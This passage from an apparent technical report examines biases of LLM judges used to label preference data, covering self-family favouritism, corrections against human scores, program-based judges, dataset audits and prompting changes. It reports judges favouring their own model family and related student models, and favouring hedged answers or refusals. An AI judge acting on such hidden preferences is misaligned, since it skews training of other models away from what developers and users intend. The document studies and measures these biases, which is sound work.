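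The mix of developers on the panel also matters. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families. All four favoured answers from their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Replacing a panel balanced evenly across families with an unbalanced one changed the winner in 18.5% of comparisons. A panel should therefore not have several members from one family. If other companies' models wrote some of the answers, the developer should also check whether the panel includes models from the same families.

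Statistical methods can improve a panel's scores. *CARE* (2026) models the judges' scores as a mixture of true quality and other factors that influence several judges at once, then tries to separate them. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe subtracting a penalty from uncertain scores. A developer could base this penalty on how much the judges disagree, but it wouldn't correct a bias the judges share, because a shared bias doesn't make them disagree.

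### Measuring the bias and subtracting it

To find a bias that all the judges share, the developer needs a standard from outside the panel, usually human scores. For example, people and a judge could score the same sample of answers out of 10.

| Answers | Judge's average | People's average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 7.4 | 6.6 | +0.8 |
| Plain | 7.0 | 6.8 | +0.2 |

The judge scores every answer at least 0.2 too high, and this shared 0.2 doesn't affect which answer wins a comparison. It scores hedged answers 0.8 too high, which gives them an advantage of 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6. The developer can subtract 0.6 from every hedged answer's score before making preference pairs. If the judge gives a hedged answer 7.5 and a plain one 7.1, the corrected scores are 6.9 and 7.1, and the plain answer wins.

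The sample has to be fairly large. If the gap between the judge's score and people's typically varies by 1.5 points from answer to answer, 100 answers of each kind give a margin of error of about 0.4, so a measured bias of 0.6 could really be between 0.2 and 1.0. With 400 of each, the margin falls to 0.2.

In the study of preference leakage, only a correction like this greatly reduced the judge's favouritism towards related student models. In medicine, *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) describes a jury of models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that scored diagnoses. The three agreed closely with one another but were consistently stricter than panels of human experts, so the researchers calibrated the jury on 300 expert scores.

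*JudgeProfile* extends the idea to many qualities at once. The judge marks which answer has more of each of 87 attributes, such as detail or empathy. The researchers replace its overall verdict with a weighted combination of these judgments, using weights learned from reference labels. Average agreement with reference labels on new examples rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The team also compared this method with fine-tuning the judge on four models. The method did better on all four with 256 labels from each data source, but fine-tuning did better on three of them with the full training set.

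This could suit a developer who wants a rival's reading ability without its priorities, and the developer can inspect the weights. But checking 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 queries per pair, although a six-attribute version needs only 12. The quality of the weights also depends on the quality of the labels. Some of the reference labels in the study came from AI judges, and a developer who used those would be replacing one model's priorities with another's.

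If the judge is downloadable, the developer can also read its internal activity. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained small classifiers on that activity, using human labels. On a test designed so that the more polished answer is the worse one, the verdicts of 50 judges agreed with people 45.6% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the classifiers. A rule that always chose the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so much of the gain could come from learning that length was misleading. After the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features, the classifiers still scored 68.6%.

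The benefit nearly vanished on more ordinary data. On Chatbot Arena's pairs, the best classifiers agreed with people 63.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the judges' own verdicts averaged over both orders of each pair. The method is most useful when a surface feature misleads the judge, and it won't work on GPT or Claude because outsiders can't see their internal activity.

Retraining the judge has the same requirement. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to reject bad answers with an added tempting feature, such as a fake citation or a confident tone. The researchers report that this reduced bias with little loss of general ability. Their list of 12 biases includes length, flattery, gender and race, but not refusals or political stance, which are harder to separate from quality.

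These corrections address only the biases someone thought to measure. They can also go out of date, because the trained model's writing changes as it learns and the judge may react differently to the new style.

### Replacing opinions with programs

Automatic checks on maths and code keep a judge's preferences out of the grade, but as Liu and colleagues note, they don't cover helpfulness, safety, tone or style.

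In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) tried to extend programs to this area. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write 80 short Python programs that score answers, each following one of ten rubrics. A program for logical coherence, for example, measures how far the vocabulary drifts between parts of an answer and deducts points for contradictions. The team kept fewer than 20 programs for each dataset, choosing those that best matched existing preference labels, and combined their votes.

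The programs picked the preferred answer 78.1% of the time on average across five datasets, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5. They were very cheap to use for training a reward model, as this comparison on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets shows.

| Dataset and source of labels | Cost of labels | Reward model's accuracy on the same dataset | Score on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, GPT-4 | $363.97 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
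| Prometheus, programs | $7.21 | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM, GPT-4 | $296.37 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM, programs | $6.49 | 82.8% | 61.6% |

Reward models trained on the programs' labels scored higher on RewardBench, but none of the reward models was good, given that guessing would score about 50%. The programs' cost advantage is more convincing than their quality advantage.

Programs still carry the rival's preferences, because Claude chose what to measure and how much each feature should count. Their biases are easier to edit because people can read the code, but the edits still need testing. Adding rich formatting to one of two equally good answers changed the programs' verdict in 23.1% of cases, more than for any of the nine language models in the comparison. After a coding agent removed the bonuses for bullet points, numbered lists and headings, that figure fell to 13.7%, but the formatted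 answer won slightly more often, 53.3% of the time instead of 48.9%.

Programs are better suited to judging narrower questions. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) had a language model write programs that judge whether a document is relevant to a search topic. The programs agreed with human assessors about as well as Claude Sonnet judges did, and cost $0.17 to $0.49 per topic. It is much harder to write a program that judges whether an answer about abortion is fair to both sides.

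### Auditing the labels before training

A developer can inspect a preference dataset before training a model on it. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) presents a method that starts with the labels in such a dataset and looks for principles that would explain them. A language model proposes reasons why one answer beat another, software groups similar reasons together, and the method tests each candidate principle on the data. The principles that best reproduce the labels form a short constitution.

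As a test, the researchers reversed the labels in a dataset so that the worse answers were marked as better. The recovered constitution included a principle that favours "incorrect or nonsensical logic", but also one that favours clear and concise lists of key takeaways, even though such lists aren't a sign of a bad answer. The method can reveal a dataset's main tendency, but some of the principles it finds may be accidental.

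*Feedback Forensics* builds on this method and adds a standard list of traits. An AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments, says which answer in each pair shows more of a trait. The software then compares this with the preference label:

strength = agreement beyond chance × share of pairs where the answers differ on the trait

Suppose one answer is noticeably longer in 80% of pairs, and the label favours the longer one in 70% of those. Chance would give 50%, so the agreement beyond chance is (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.4. The strength is 0.4 × 0.8, or 0.32. A negative strength means the labels discourage the trait.

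Findeis and colleagues used this to compare GPT-4 Turbo with four sets of human labels on the same data.

| Trait of the preferred answer | Human experts | Human non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored length about as much as the non-experts did, so replacing it with ordinary annotators would have changed little, while hiring experts would have made more difference. Its preference for formal language was more distinctive.

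A developer worried about values should look separately at the two halves of the strength measure, which are how often the pairs differ on a trait and how often the judge favors one side when they do. If only 5% of pairs compare a refusal with an answer, the strength can't exceed 0.05, even if the judge picks the refusal every time. A strong preference on a rare subject can therefore look negligible in a summary table.

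The annotator in these audits is also a language model from another company, but it detects a trait rather than deciding whether the trait is good. Judges agree on some traits far more than on others. In *JudgeProfile*, judges that had chosen different winners still agreed 91.5% of the time about which answer was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. So an audit of caution or tone is more trustworthy than an audit of truthfulness.

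### Which prompting tricks helped?

Changing the judge's instructions takes fewer resources than any of these methods. Soumik compared several such changes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Plain prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
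| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

Combining the three changes helped Claude, Llama and Gemini Flash, but had no measurable effect on Gemini Pro or GPT-4o. On a second test, where one answer was clearly better, asking twice with the order reversed and declaring a tie if the verdicts differed made the results worse. GPT-4o's agreement fell from 73.4% to 62.3% because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice overall, and raised Claude's score on the second test from 74% to 87%.

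Improving a judge's agreement with people didn't always reduce its bias. Given the same content with and without markdown formatting, four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing the formatted version, Claude scored 0.68. Step-by-step reasoning lowered this to 0.49, but the combined prompt, which had improved Claude's agreement most, raised it to 0.73. No method reduced the preference for long answers in every judge, and step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o prefer long answers when it hadn't before.

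Soumik measured verdicts but didn't train a model on them, so it's unclear how much of each change would carry over to a chatbot trained on those verdicts. The tests also covered style and length rather than morals or politics. For moral and political judgments, there is more reason to use a specific written standard and a human-labelled sample than a general instruction to judge carefully.

### A practical order of work

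A developer could combine these safeguards in four steps, starting with the cheapest.

1. **Audit the judge.** Give it pairs that differ mainly in one trait the developer cares about, such as refusing, hedging or taking a political side. With 400 pairs per trait, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, enough to detect a judge that picks the hedged answer 62% of the time. If the judge refuses to score some pairs, record which ones.
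2. **Swap the judge on a sample.** Have a judge from another family label the same 1,000 or 2,000 pairs, and ask people to label the ones where the two disagree. People should also label a random sample of the pairs where the judges agree, since a shared bias would be hidden there.
3. **Train small models under each judge.** This can be a smaller version of the experiment on shared judges proposed earlier, using only the developer's own starting model. If the budget allows, add a copy trained on human labels. The comparison should include subjects that weren't in the training data.
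4. **Test the chosen model with an unrelated judge and with people.** The judge should also compare answers without the training rubric, and people should concentrate on contested subjects.

Developers are most likely to skip the third step, but it is the only one before the final training run that measures changes in behaviour rather than bias in verdicts. A large model may respond differently from a small one, so the results are only a rough preview. If the small copies do behave differently, the developer can see which behaviour each judge encourages and decide which it wants before paying for the full run.
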